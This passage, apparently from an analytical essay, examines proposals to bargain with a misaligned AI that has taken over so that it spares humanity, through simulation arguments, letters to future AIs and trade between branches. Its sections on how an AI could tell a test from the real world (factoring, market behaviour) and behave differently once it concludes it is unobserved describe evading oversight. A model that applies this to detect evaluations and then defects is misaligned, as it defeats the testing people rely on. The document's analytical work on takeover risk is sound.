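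It is less useful for comparing simulators who could all arise from the same history. Victorious AIs, descendants who want entertainment, and companies testing video games could also arise through physics and evolution. To compare them, the AI has to estimate how often each would arise and how many simulations each would run, and it has very little evidence about either.

In the ten-planet example, the AI spares people only if *h* is less than half of *s*. If only the prior mattered, this would require the hypothesis that simulators reward killing to take more than one extra bit to describe. For a reward of 1,000 planets, less than a hundredth of a bit would be enough. But the length of a description depends on the language used, and changing the language can easily alter such a comparison by several bits. If nothing else favored one hypothesis over the other, two AIs with equally reasonable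 starting points could disagree about whether to kill everyone.

### Letters to a future AI

Some people have tried to provide evidence by writing to the AI in advance. Turchin's message is one example. In another, Matolcsi promises to fund his simulations if he lives to see a good outcome, and says he published the post mainly so that an AI would find it. *Epistle to the successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) is an open letter that revises a 2023 appeal by James Miller and three co-authors. The letter promises that its authors will be kind to any AI in their power that they think deserves moral concern, whether or not it is in a simulation.

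The AI can learn almost nothing from these texts about whether its world is real. Chakrabarti explains that a simulated AI may be reading the letter because people wrote letters like it in the real history that the simulation copies. So the AI should expect to find such letters whether or not its world is simulated. It might learn from them how people like the authors, and perhaps their descendants, would treat an AI if they won.

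Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a civilization like ours would go on to fund such tests. If it would, *s* is 0.4, and if not, *s* is 0, so the average of *s* is initially 0.2. Suppose also that letters like these appear in 90% of the civilizations that would fund the tests and in 60% of those that wouldn't. After reading the letters, the AI should raise the chance that our civilization would fund the tests to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, which raises the average of *s* to 0.24.

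The real effect may be smaller. Letters take little effort to write, only a few people have written them, and those people know that an AI may be reading. Chakrabarti's letter admits that its authors can't guarantee that their civilization will adopt their principle. Matolcsi argues that his proposal is natural and that others have also thought of it, so people in luckier branches would probably think of it too. But if it's that natural, the AI could have predicted that someone would write it down, so it would learn little from finding the text. A simulator looking for ruthless AIs would also have reason to leave the letters in the simulation, to see which AIs ignored them.

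Turchin accepts that a superintelligence could work out his arguments on its own, but he wants it to see them before it does anything irreversible. He estimates the chance that such a message would make a dangerous AI safer at around 1%. A letter may be more useful as an early reminder of such arguments than as evidence.

### Anyone can imagine a simulator

Turchin also tells the AI that the owners of its simulation may have put the idea for his message into his head. But anybody could claim that about any message, and Turchin worries that someone could use false claims to take control of future AIs for selfish ends. He tries to prevent this by making such claims first. He lists several and declares that at least one is true. The list includes the claims that he is the simulators' messenger, that he is the only source of consciousness holding the universe together, and that all later "simulation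 prophets" are frauds. But a rival could copy the list and replace Turchin's name with another.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt said that AIs that respond to simulations in this way "might get mugged for all their stuff". Each offer could look worthwhile, since the AI would give up one planet for a decent chance of ten. But if it is in base reality and accepts a thousand such offers, it loses a thousand planets and gets nothing.

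Matolcsi replied that he wants a fair trade and isn't trying to rob the AI. He granted that the first AI to take over might reason badly enough for others to exploit it in the long run. But he thinks it is quite likely to consider human simulators first, in which case people would get their concession before anyone else. This could work, because the approved behaviour includes the AI rewriting its own code to protect people, which no later bargain could undo. However, if the AI first thought of a simulator who hated humans, it might rewrite its code so that it would never spare them.

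An AI that shares human goals could have the same weakness. Turchin concedes that once an AI decides it is in a simulation, it may stop serving its actual creators and try to please imaginary ones, whose goals may be bad. Developers of a friendly AI would therefore want to make it immune to this kind of argument.

They could try to do this by making the AI value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of nature and will last for trillions of years. A simulation that ended soon after a test wouldn't qualify, so the AI would act as though its world were real. A simulation that did qualify would be so detailed and long-lasting that its inhabitants would matter as much as anyone else.

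A strict version of this rule would make the AI foolish in some situations. If a voice spoke from every electron in the universe at once, it would have to dismiss the voice as a fluke. A milder version multiplies the value of everything that happens in a world by a factor *r*, which is close to 1 for ordinary worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. The condition for sparing people then becomes

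(1 − *q*)*r*(*s* − *h*)*R* > *qc*.

If *r* is 0.001, *h* is zero, and the other numbers are those in the ten-planet example, the reward would have to exceed 5,000 planets. Simulators could still influence the AI by promising more, so its goal also needs a limit on how much any outcome can be worth. But if the AI really is in a simulation, ignoring the people who run it could be disastrous for the AI and for everyone it is trying to help.

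The barrier would also block Matolcsi's offer, because an AI that ignores hostile simulators will ignore friendly ones too. It would protect an AI that shares its developers' goals, but it would also remove one of the few reasons a misaligned AI might have to spare them. The developers may not lose much, since the barrier is part of the goal they intend to give the AI, and an AI that didn't acquire that goal may not have acquired the barrier either. The worst result for them would be an AI that acquired the barrier but no concern for people.

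## Could an AI tell that it is not in a simulation?

The calculations so far have taken *q*, the probability that the AI's world is real, as given. But an AI that has just taken over can look for evidence that its world is real. If it finds enough, no reward that simulators have the resources to give would make it spare the Earth. Whether it can find enough depends on who might be running the simulation. People today could build only fairly crude simulations. If humans ever build a friendly AI and settle a large part of the universe, their descendants could build far better ones.

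### What gives a crude simulation away

Some AI researchers hope to keep an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this a few times, so that it would suspect another simulation when they deployed it in the real world. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this would fail. AIs can already often tell when people are testing them, and the real world would differ from the simulations in ways that a smarter AI could hardly miss.

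A training environment usually needs much less computing power than the AI does, whereas the real world contains vastly more. Soares suggested in 2022 that an AI could test for this difference by looking for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If the data centres in the AI's world produced the factors, the AI could multiply them to check them, and simulators without the computing power to find the factors couldn't have faked them.

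The real world also explains how the AI came to exist, because it contains evolved primates who build computers, and its laws of physics could produce both. The laws of the computer game Minecraft could never have produced the AI, so an AI that found itself there would know that someone outside the game had put it there. The supplement adds that the real laws are simple enough to look like the laws of a whole world rather than those of a game with an AI attached.

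Another test uses the stock market. Suppose the AI makes a trade that only a superintelligence would think of, and people make a billion trades in response over the next day. The AI's operators could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but according to the supplement, they could not plausibly fake a billion that respond to the AI's move as intelligent people would.

The AI would need to be very sure that it was not in a test, though. Suppose the company would release an AI that spared the people in its test and erase one that didn't, and that ruling the real universe is worth a billion planets to the AI. Sparing people in the test gains it nearly a billion planets, and sparing them in the real world loses it one. It should therefore spare them unless it thinks the chance that it is in the test is below about one in a billion. Becoming that sure takes about 30 bits of evidence, the amount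 of information in 30 coin tosses. A day of realistic trading would probably supply that much.

### A richer simulator

Matolcsi accepts that nobody with today's technology could fool the AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he replies that this doesn't show what a civilization spread across many galaxies could do. Such a civilization could run a billion simulated traders as intelligent as people and factor the number. It could also use physical planets, his fallback proposal, where the people and markets would be real and only the sky would be fake.

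Such simulators could also tamper with what the AI sees, or even with its thinking. If it tried to estimate how likely humans were to build a friendly AI, for example, they could make its estimate too low. An AI in base reality that reached a low estimate would then have to wonder whether anyone had tampered with it. Matolcsi isn't sure it would be ethical to do this to a mind one had created, and thinks his plan could probably work without it.

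He also suggests giving some simulated Earths a much smaller universe than the real one, so that an AI there might suspect the simulators' universe was far larger than its own. This would work on those AIs, but it wouldn't protect the Earth in base reality, where the AI would see a large universe and know it wasn't in this type of simulation.

The supplement concedes in a note that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators far more advanced than its makers. It answers, as Soares does, that such simulators might not care what the AI did to humans. But that is a claim about what simulators want, and it doesn't show that the AI could detect them.

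### Committing before looking

Matolcsi's simulators require the AI to rewrite itself before it starts testing whether its world is real. He counts three things as testing:

- building successors clever enough to see through the deception;
- starting to colonize space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to simulate a much bigger world;
- running computations that the AI expects to be very expensive for the simulators.

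He doubts that the AI could do anything that would take a great deal of computing power to simulate unless it left the planet. He also rules out a crueller test, in which the AI creates a being that can never be glad it exists, to see whether decent simulators would step in.

The rewriting may be difficult because the AI has to make sure that neither it nor any later version ever drops the commitment. Its creators failed to solve much the same problem, and the AI has to solve it while it is still early enough in its development to be fooled. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs, and points out that it would want to solve the problem anyway before building its own successors.

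An agent normally has no reason to turn down free evidence, because it can always ignore what it learns. Here the evidence isn't free, because the AI forfeits the reward if the simulators catch it looking. Let *u* be the chance that they don't notice, and suppose that looking would settle the question. An AI that looks first, and then spares people only if it is in a simulation, can expect (1 − *q*)*suR*, where *s* is again the share of simulators who reward sparing and *R* is the reward. An AI that commits without looking can expect (1 − *q*)*sR* − *qc*, where *c* is the cost of sparing people in base reality. Committing is better when

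(1 − *q*)*s*(1 − *u*)*R* > *qc*.

In the ten-planet example, with even odds and a fifth of simulators rewarding sparing, *u* has to be below 0.5. If the reward is 100 planets, *u* can be as high as 0.95. So refusing evidence can be rational even if the simulators are fairly careless.

But the rule can't stop the AI from noticing things by accident. Suppose it has already seen something 100 times as likely in base reality as in a simulation. If it began with even odds, the smallest reward that would persuade it rises from five planets to 500. The simulators can avoid this only by making their worlds look just like the real one from the start.

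Philosophers have also considered whether people should refuse to investigate whether they are in a simulation. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene argues that we shouldn't run experiments to find out whether we are in a simulation of our simulators' ancestors. The simulators probably want to know how their own history could have gone differently. If their subjects discover that they are simulated and behave differently because of it, the simulation is no longer useful and the simulators may end it. Critics reply that the discovery would hardly affect ordinary life, and that simulators might be just as interested in worlds whose inhabitants know they are simulated.

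Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) also argues that there is little danger in wondering whether we are simulated. People who simulate universes have probably wondered the same about themselves, so they would expect their subjects to do so. The essay gives more weight to the risk that simulators will shut down a world that uses too much computing power. Its argument doesn't help an AI facing Matolcsi's simulators. They rely on the AI thinking about simulations, but if it investigates before committing, they give it no planets and at best a server to run on.

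Two commenters disagreed about a stronger demand, that an AI keep its initial estimate of the chance that it is being tested, even after finding evidence that its world is real. One had argued that a superintelligence would initially give a small but sufficient probability to being in a test of whether it would spare its creators. The other answered that only the posterior matters, meaning the probability after the AI has considered the evidence, and that a superintelligence would simply know whether it was in such a test. The first replied that the AI would refuse to lower its estimate, because an AI that lowered it on finding such evidence couldn't be trusted, since it would find that evidence once it was released.

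The second commenter separated two hypotheses: that someone created the universe to see whether the AI would spare its creators, and that someone created it to see whether the AI would hold on to the first hypothesis whatever the evidence. This commenter argued that the AI would have reason to ignore evidence only if it thought the second hypothesis was quite likely, perhaps 10%. But that hypothesis is more complicated, so it starts out less likely, and by the time evidence had made it likely enough, the AI would already have revised its estimate of the first. The other commenter thought the two were almost equally likely, because a test would be useless if an AI could pass it and then betray people in the real world. He also thought that almost any probability would give the AI reason to ignore evidence, since it cares about its goals and has no reason to value accurate beliefs for their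 own sake.

The second commenter is right that an AI that has seen strong evidence can't easily make itself doubt it, and that it needs accurate beliefs for everything else it does. But the first commenter also mentioned that the AI could get around this by committing to spare people and then believing whatever the evidence supports. Matolcsi's simulators ask for that. The probability the AI needs in order to commit depends on how large the reward is compared with the Earth, so it isn't fixed at 10% or at nearly zero. A CDT agent has to commit before it looks at the evidence, but an updateless agent could look first and still spare people, if the simulators rewarded only AIs that would do so even after learning that their world was real.

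### When the winner runs simulations too

Suppose the AI follows the rule and doesn't look. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq considered a victorious AI that runs simulations of young AIs. Bushnaq calculated how many it would have to run for its younger self to think it was probably in one of them and not in a simulation run by humans.

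Let *p* be the probability that humans win and *n* the number of simulations they run if they do. The AI wants its younger self to put the chance of being in a human-run simulation at only *p*′. If humans rarely win, it needs to run about

*n* × *p* ÷ *p*′

simulations. Suppose *p* is 0.01, *n* is a million and *p*′ is 0.001. The AI then has to run about ten million. To see why, imagine 100 worlds. Humans win in one of them and run a million simulations, while AIs win in the other 99 and run ten million each, or 990 million in all. Only about one young AI in a thousand is then in a human-run simulation. Bushnaq thinks the AI could afford this easily, because each simulation could be short and crude.

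But simulations that offer no reward don't affect the comparison. In these 100 worlds, the human winners give young AIs that spare people ten planets in each simulation, or ten million planets in total. In the 99 worlds that AIs really take over, sparing people loses them 99 planets in total. A policy of sparing people therefore gains about 100,000 times what it loses, whether AIs run 990 million simulations of their own or none. Matolcsi made the same point in his reply, saying that the rewards take far more resources than running the simulations.

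To offer more than the humans, the victorious AIs would have to give more than ten million planets in total, or about 101,000 each, to save one planet each. The paperclip AI's younger self would also gain nothing from the gift, because it wants paperclips and the AI would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway.

An AI that cares about its own survival is harder to rule out. Matolcsi admits that it might conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and let all the copies live forever. He doesn't know how the young AI should reason about that. He still expects it to leave people alone, because it would give up very little by doing so and would improve its chances if humans are running the simulation.

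The victorious AI would also need a reason to run these simulations. Once it has won, nothing it does can affect what its younger self believed, so a CDT agent wouldn't run them. An updateless agent might, if it thought that a policy of running them would have helped. But an updateless agent would have compared the total rewards when it was young, and the number of simulations wouldn't have worried it.

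Bushnaq himself doubts that either side needs to run huge numbers of simulations. He compares the situation to a fight over a chocolate pie in which Alice would almost certainly beat Bob. They might settle by giving Bob a small share, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning, and simulating Alice many times wouldn't help him. Bushnaq doesn't know whether a share set this way would keep humanity alive for a billion years or only one. Greenblatt answered that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to stop the AI from killing everyone, and that humans and other evolved species would probably control far more than that.

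Matolcsi would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over may reason less carefully than Bushnaq assumes and simply count copies. Such an AI might spare people because it thought it was probably in a human-run simulation. But it would stop worrying about those simulations if it expected its older self to run ten times as many.

### Simulating the wrong AI

Soares raised a different problem in his discussion with Matolcsi. The humans who win will not have built the paperclip AI, so they have to guess which AIs took over elsewhere. He compares this to guessing the positions of the particles in a gas that started in a corner of a chamber and has since spread out. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement, but almost none of these would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, he argues, the humans could invent any number of plausible histories that end in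 an AI takeover, but almost none would match a history that physics produced from the big bang.

The argument uses entropy, which measures in bits how widely probability is spread. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. If the simulators' guesses are spread more widely than the real AIs by *N* bits, only about one simulation in 2ᴺ will contain an AI of a kind that really exists. A real AI should therefore be almost certain that it isn't simulated, unless the humans pay to run an enormous number of simulations.

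Suppose there are 10,000 branches. Humans win in 100 of them and run 1,000 simulations each, or 100,000 in total. AIs win in the other 9,900. There are 1,000 equally common kinds of these AIs, so each kind takes over about ten real worlds. If the humans know which kinds these are, they simulate each one 100 times, and a paperclip AI should be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation. But if the humans can only narrow the possibilities down to a million kinds, they simulate each kind only 0.1 times on average. A paperclip AI that knows it is one of the 1,000 real kinds should then be 99% sure that its world is real.

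Matolcsi answers that a young AI can't tell which of the million kinds really take over worlds, so it has to count all 100,000 simulations against the 9,900 real takeovers, and it should still be 91% sure that it is simulated. It may notice that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, or that the people have two eyes. Each of these details is surprising, but no more surprising in a simulation than in base reality, so the AI learns nothing from them about whether it is simulated.

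Soares replied that an AI should look for the simplest explanation of what it sees, which is that its world grew from the big bang in the ordinary way. An AI that explained the same observations as a simulation would also have to specify which of the many possible simulations it was in. Matolcsi objected that an AI in base reality also has to specify its branch, its planet and its time. Soares granted that an AI that couldn't trace its history back to the big bang would be making a leap by assuming it had such a history. He thought the leap was safe because the AIs that would make it wrongly don't exist. But if human winners simulated some of those AIs, they would exist and their assumption would be false.

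He called the step an inelegant hack, and said nobody has a good theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason about such things. Matolcsi became frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet on what independent judges would say, and Soares was willing to take it.

Matolcsi seems to be right about a young AI. An older one might learn which kinds of AI really take over, and its confidence that it isn't in a simulation would then move towards 99%. If all simulators rewarded sparing, they would have to offer it more than 99 planets. The example's million kinds of AI are about 1,000 times as many as the real ones, a difference of ten bits, and each further bit would double the number of planets needed. Soares estimates that at about 75 bits the human winners couldn't secure even one star for the losers, even if they offered everything they had. The simulators therefore can't let the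 AI work out which histories are real before it commits, just as they can't allow other kinds of testing.

### Evidence from inside a simulation

An older objection to simulation arguments is that they undermine their own evidence. The paperclip AI infers that simulations are possible from what it knows about physics and computers. But if it is in a simulation, it has only studied simulated physics, and the simulators' world may be quite different.

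Bostrom has replied that the conclusion holds either way. If we are in a simulation, then simulations are possible. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is reliable and his original argument works. The second half of this reply is confusing, because if we aren't in a simulation, no evidence about computers can make it true that we are. The AI also seems to be choosing which evidence to believe, since it trusts its world when it estimates how many simulations there will be, but doubts it when it asks whether it is in one.

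A better version of the argument starts before the AI has observed anything. Suppose a world contains one real takeover and nine simulated ones, and a different laboratory built the AI in each. A laboratory's name is no more likely to belong to the real takeover than to any of the simulated ones, so after learning which laboratory built it, the AI should still put its chance of being in the real one at 10%. This argument works even if the AI's evidence about physics is unreliable, as long as worlds like this were reasonably likely to begin with. Matolcsi uses the same reasoning when he says that the AI can't learn whether it is in a simulation from details such as gravity.

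The difficulty is in comparing worlds with different numbers of copies of the AI. Suppose that, before it observes anything, the AI is almost certain that there is a single takeover and no simulations. It gives a probability of one in a billion to a world with 10²⁴ simulated takeovers, all exactly like the one it sees. If the AI is a halfer, it doesn't treat the number of copies as evidence, so it stays almost certain that its world is real. A thirder counts copies, so it multiplies one billionth by 10²⁴ and gets odds of 10¹⁵ to one that it is simulated. The thirder would reach much the same conclusion even if everything it had learned about physics suggested that simulations were impossible.

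If every simulator in that world rewarded sparing, the halfer would give up the Earth only for more than a billion planets in each simulation, while the thirder would do so for anything more than a millionth of a billionth of a planet.

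## Would the humans who succeed pay for those who failed?

In Matolcsi's proposal, the planets that would reward an AI for sparing its creators come from humans in branches where AI turned out well. Those humans are already safe. They would give up planets they could have used themselves so that other people would survive in a branch they can never visit.

Some people who discussed *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* preferred to describe this as a trade between branches, without simulations. An AI that cares about what happens in other branches can spare people because it predicts that the humans who succeeded there would compensate it, without wondering whether its own world is real. Matolcsi agrees that the two descriptions are largely equivalent. Under either one, it isn't obvious that the humans who succeeded would have enough resources to compensate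 the AI, or that they would choose to.

### What the winners could afford

Let *w* be the share of branches in which humans win, counting each branch in proportion to its probability, and suppose that misaligned AIs win the rest. Suppose also that an AI loses a fraction *k* of its resources by sparing people, and that human winners set aside a fraction *f* of theirs to pay for this. If both could reach about the same amount, an AI with linear value that weighs all the branches should accept when

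*wf* > (1 − *w*)*k*.

The winners can't give away more than they have, so *f* can't be above 1, and the rescue is possible only if *w* is larger than about *k*. Redwood Research estimates that *k* is well under a billionth if the AI preserves the Earth, and perhaps a trillionth if it only keeps people running as uploaded minds.

| Share of branches that humans win | Share of their resources needed to preserve the Earth (*k* = 10⁻⁹) | Share needed to keep uploads (*k* = 10⁻¹²) |
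|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 billionth | 1 trillionth |
| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths | 9 trillionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 millionth | 1 billionth |
| 1 in 10 billion | more than everything | 1% |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | more than everything | more than everything |

The last row uses Soares's hypothetical, in which humans would have needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, to win. They then win in one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². He thinks an AI could reach roughly that many stars, so the survivors could give up their whole universe and barely get one star for the losers. With the higher count of 10²⁴ star systems used earlier, they could get about 26, which is still far less than a billionth of what the AI has.

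Soares argues that humans could win in such a small share of branches even though many people give humanity a 20% chance or better. A 20% chance of winning doesn't mean that humans win in 20% of branches. Someone can be unsure whether making an AI share human goals is easy or hard, even though the answer is the same in every branch. If it's easy enough, humans win almost everywhere, and if it's too hard for them, they win almost nowhere. He compares this to the speed of light. A person might give one-in-a-billion odds that something can exceed it without concluding that one photon in every billion does.

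If he's right, the branches where humans fail are mostly ones where the problem was too hard for them. In that case, hardly any rich humans exist to make the trade, so it is least feasible when people need it.

### Near relatives and distant ones

Matolcsi would start the count 200 years ago rather than today, because the payers only have to come from a civilization similar enough to ours that somebody there would think of the same plan. He also thinks history is chaotic enough that fewer than 75 coincidences would be needed, even over a few years. For example, a war over Taiwan could halt computer chip production while the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for genetically enhanced babies and legalizes the experiments.

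Soares had been considering a range of starting points. At one end are people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. Almost every version of them dies, so almost none survive to rescue the others. At the other end is all evolved life. Much of it may have survived, but the survivors would have an enormous number of failed civilizations to rescue. In between, branches that split off earlier include more survivors, but those survivors have less reason to choose these particular victims.

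His point about close relatives is hard to dispute, but his point about distant relatives depends on how often they fail. If a fraction *w* of civilizations succeed, each winner has (1 − *w*)/*w* losers to rescue. If a tenth succeed, each winner has nine to rescue, however large the group is. Distant rescuers would have too many people to save only if success were rare among them as well, or if saving each civilization were much harder than Redwood's figures suggest.

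Greenblatt thinks success is common enough. He guesses that evolved life ends up controlling about half of all resources, that it cares a lot about not being exterminated, and that it is often willing to give up a moderate amount to rescue others. Even if its share were only one in a thousand, he thinks it could prevent the worst slaughter using few of its resources. According to the table, each winner would then have to give up about a millionth of what it has. Greenblatt presents these claims about unknown species as guesses.

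He and Matolcsi also tried to show that Soares's own career was evidence against the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose that Soares is 35, and that a takeover would be one part in ten billion more likely if he had never been born. (Matolcsi argued that if Soares's work mattered much less than that, he should be buying bed nets to prevent malaria instead.) A quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether his parents had him or another child, so a single coincidence could raise the share of winning branches by about one in ten billion, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even a coincidence ten years ago could have spared him an illness and given him an extra week of work. That week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would raise the share by about one in ten trillion.

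But one in ten billion is an average over worlds where the problem is manageable and worlds where it's hopeless, as Greenblatt partly concedes. Soares can do his work for the sake of the manageable worlds and still think that almost no branch survives in the hopeless ones. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, because they could change which people were born. His best guess was that a doomed world would need more than 75 if they started today, but he hadn't thought about it much. Even if Greenblatt's figure were right for the doomed worlds, the winners could pay for uploads but not for the Earth.

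One reader of Redwood's notes gave a 1% chance that trade with surviving human branches would make an AI care about people even slightly, because he expected those branches to be too sparse to have much to offer. So the plan probably has enough resources only if the contributors include people whose history split from ours long ago, or other species.

### Insurance against failure

Greenblatt suggests that other species might pay as a kind of mutual insurance. Civilizations that can't yet tell whether they will succeed could all adopt a policy under which those that succeed pay for those that fail. He asks Soares to imagine all the civilizations that seem about as competent as ours, each with an 85% chance of losing control. Their failures are surely correlated, but he expects more than one in a thousand to survive even if the problem turns out to be in the hardest tenth of the possibilities.

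Soares restated the plan with numbers. Suppose each surviving civilization spends a millionth of its resources on the scheme, one civilization in a thousand survives, and the AIs charge a thousand times more to cover distance, fees and the need to outbid everyone else. The civilizations that failed then get a millionth × a thousandth × a thousandth, or a trillionth of a universe. In the table, that is about enough to keep them as uploads.

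He had three doubts about whether they would get even this. Civilizations as unprepared as ours might nearly all fail together. Other buyers might offer the AI a better deal. And aliens might buy the wrong thing, such as a budget of wishes for each human, which many people would use in ways that killed them.

Soares also doubted that better-prepared civilizations would join, just as nobody would share a cancer insurance policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined before he ever smoked. A civilization that now gives itself even odds, but could learn by thinking harder that it is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, would rather sign before it finds out. Soares answered that this sounds like a contract that becomes void if you read the small print. He thought a competent civilization would be suspicious and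 look for better uses of its insurance budget. For example, it could pay off an AI that its own rebels might have launched too early, since it would know far more about that AI than about ours.

It is fair to ask an insurance buyer to commit while she doesn't know the outcome. But these buyers' payment would be due long after they had won. By then they would know they were among the competent ones, so they would pay only if they were updateless about their own competence or cared about the losers anyway.

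James Faville, another participant, pointed out that present-day humans can't make such a deal, because they can't yet make their decisions depend on what aliens do. A friendly AI would make it instead, in the worlds where humans managed to build one. He added that people buy insurance because they are averse to risk, and a deal that looks excellent on average doesn't help them if they get nothing in the world they turn out to be in. A risk-averse civilization would therefore want partners that exist and can deliver what they promise. If humans fail in virtually every branch, their friendly AI isn't such a partner, and the aliens would do better to insure with someone else.

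An AI that isn't buying insurance can take more risk. Faville thinks it might trade with a friendly human-built AI that it gave only some chance of existing before it knew how hard the problem was. The friendly AI's resources would then be weighted by something like Soares's 15% chance of success instead of 2⁻⁷⁵. That would be enough to trade for the rescue, but the paperclip AI would have to give weight to worlds it has since shown to be impossible. If the problem was always too hard for humans, no branch contains a friendly AI to compensate it, and it gets nothing for sparing the Earth. Faville put the chance that some insurance trade would save a substantial part of humanity at 30%, if nothing requiring fewer resources did.

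Soares also thought that the humans who were saved would deserve little credit. He compared them to a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepts the comparison when the rescuers are a distant civilization. But if the rescuers have the same genes and childhoods as people alive now, he thinks that whether people here are willing to pay is closely connected to whether the rescuers pay.

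### Paying an AI whose goal nobody knows

Humans who survive in one branch and want to pay an AI that killed the humans in another have to know what that AI likes. Soares points out that if humans survive in 1% of branches, the other 99% won't all contain paperclip AIs. Perhaps the AIs make paperclips in 1% of branches, giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on through a very long list.

A commenter tried to show that the list is too long. If it takes 100 bits to specify the goal of a misaligned AI, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, or about 10³⁰. Giving ten planets to an AI with each goal would take 10³¹ planets. Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so that many Earths would need about 10⁸¹ atoms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ protons.

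Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to pay everyone. Each group of winners can use a quantum random number to choose one goal and pay only for that. Let *m* be the fraction of victorious AIs that want paperclips, and suppose the winners choose paperclips with the same frequency. Paperclip AIs as a group then accept when

*wmf* > (1 − *w*)*mk*,

and *m* cancels out, so the trade costs no more with 10³⁰ goals than with one.

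For this to work, the winners have to choose each goal about as often as AIs have it. Judging by Soares's comparison with the gas, that would be very hard. If only one guess in a thousand is a goal that some victorious AI has, the winners need to give a thousand times as much.

Paying simulated AIs in planets may avoid the problem, because each AI can use its planets as it likes and the winners don't have to guess its goal. Matolcsi gives the example of a paperclip AI and a corkscrew AI, one in base reality and the other in a simulation, where neither can tell which it is in. The simulated AI gets ten planets if it gives one up, while the real AI gets nothing for doing the same. He expects both to give up the planet, even though the simulators never offered anyone paperclips. However, the real AI would refuse if it could work out that simulated AIs tend to want corkscrews and real ones tend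 to want paperclips.

While settling the terms of their $100 bet, Soares conceded to Matolcsi that the winners might not have to invent AIs. They could watch for other species in their own part of the universe that were about to launch a misaligned AI, stay hidden, and reward that AI if it spared its makers. Such an AI has a real history and a real goal, so its goal can't reveal it as invented. But such species may not exist nearby, and hiding from them may take a lot of resources. Soares later agreed with another commenter that it would still be hard to fool a superintelligence with an invented history. Matolcsi would run invented histories as well, in case an AI found that it had no friendly aliens within reach.

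### Whether they would want to

A total utilitarian who thinks any settled planet is as good as any other should vote against the payments. Suppose humans win in half of all branches and pay ten planets for each Earth. Averaged over the branches, a paperclip AI gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets, and the utilitarian loses the same amount. If humans win in only 5% of branches, the utilitarian would gain 0.45 planets by paying ten, but the AI would lose 0.45 and refuse, and no other payment would leave both better off.

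Soares has another reason to expect a refusal: he guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun together than alone in separate rooms. If so, winners should want to keep their resources together rather than spread them across branches.

The trade makes sense for people who value each additional planet less than the last, or whose priority is that people alive now survive. If someone values the Earth's inhabitants as much as a million other planets, giving up ten planets for each Earth saved is an easy decision, even if humans win in only one branch in a thousand. For every branch where humans win, 999 Earths would be saved, which are worth 999 million planets to her. She could give about 10,000 planets in return, far more than a paperclip AI would need in exchange for sparing those 999 Earths.

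One commenter observed, though, that if such a person only cares that these particular people go on living somewhere, the winners could run copies of them at home and ask the AI only to kill the originals painlessly. Matolcsi admitted that arguments like this had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he compared his moral views to a parliament, and said the members who want ordinary life on Earth to continue still hold far more than one in a hundred million of the seats.

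He thinks a few such people would be enough. If the universe were divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, which is his upper estimate of what an AI would lose through a year's delay. If humans won half the time, 80 people could cover that loss by giving up their entire shares. If humans won a tenth of the time, it would take 720. According to Redwood's notes, a small minority of potential rescuers might also pay enough even if nearly all of them had better uses for their resources.

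But someone who cares a little about a thing may still give it nothing. A commenter on the forum version of Redwood Research's notes imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. She buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. The commenter doubted that a slightly caring AI would give up a galaxy for the Earth, but the same reasoning applies to a human winner who always finds something slightly better to do with each planet. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to spend the billionth, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. That seems right about people deciding the fate of an Earth they can see, but the winners would never see the Earth they were deciding about, and some may find it easier to leave out of their plans.

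### A promise to one's younger self

Matolcsi worries that he himself might not follow through. He is now afraid that AI will kill everyone he knows, so giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent it seems obviously worthwhile. But if humanity wins, he and his friends will have survived, and a million years later he may look at ten excellent planets, decide that he was a total utilitarian all along, and keep them. He wanted to make a commitment now so that his future self would still give them up.

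Wei Dai replied that nothing people do today can bind those who control the future. A promise would only be one agent yelling at another to do something it doesn't want to do. A child might promise to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grew up, but as an adult he would ignore the promise.

Matolcsi liked the example but changed the amount. He thought that if the child solemnly promised to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures, the adult would usually keep the promise. Matolcsi was asking for about the same share.

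Dai doubted this too. Money matters less to people the more they have, partly because they run out of good ways to spend it, so a rich adult wouldn't miss such a tiny fraction. But a future utilitarian who turns planets into happy lives would get as much from the last planet as from the first. If she gave up a hundred-millionth of 10²⁴ star systems, she would lose the full value of 10¹⁶ star systems. Another commenter had known a few adults who kept promises of this kind that they had made to themselves, but agreed that most people don't.

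Dai's argument is persuasive about utilitarians, who are the most likely to break the promise. His argument matters less if many non-utilitarians also share in the future, because someone who wants to be a person who keeps his word could pay without regretting it. Dai allowed that people might pay out of moral uncertainty, in case they owed something to their former selves, though he didn't expect future people to think that way. He also said that if he followed an updateless policy in future, it would be because he then thought it right, not because he had once committed to it.

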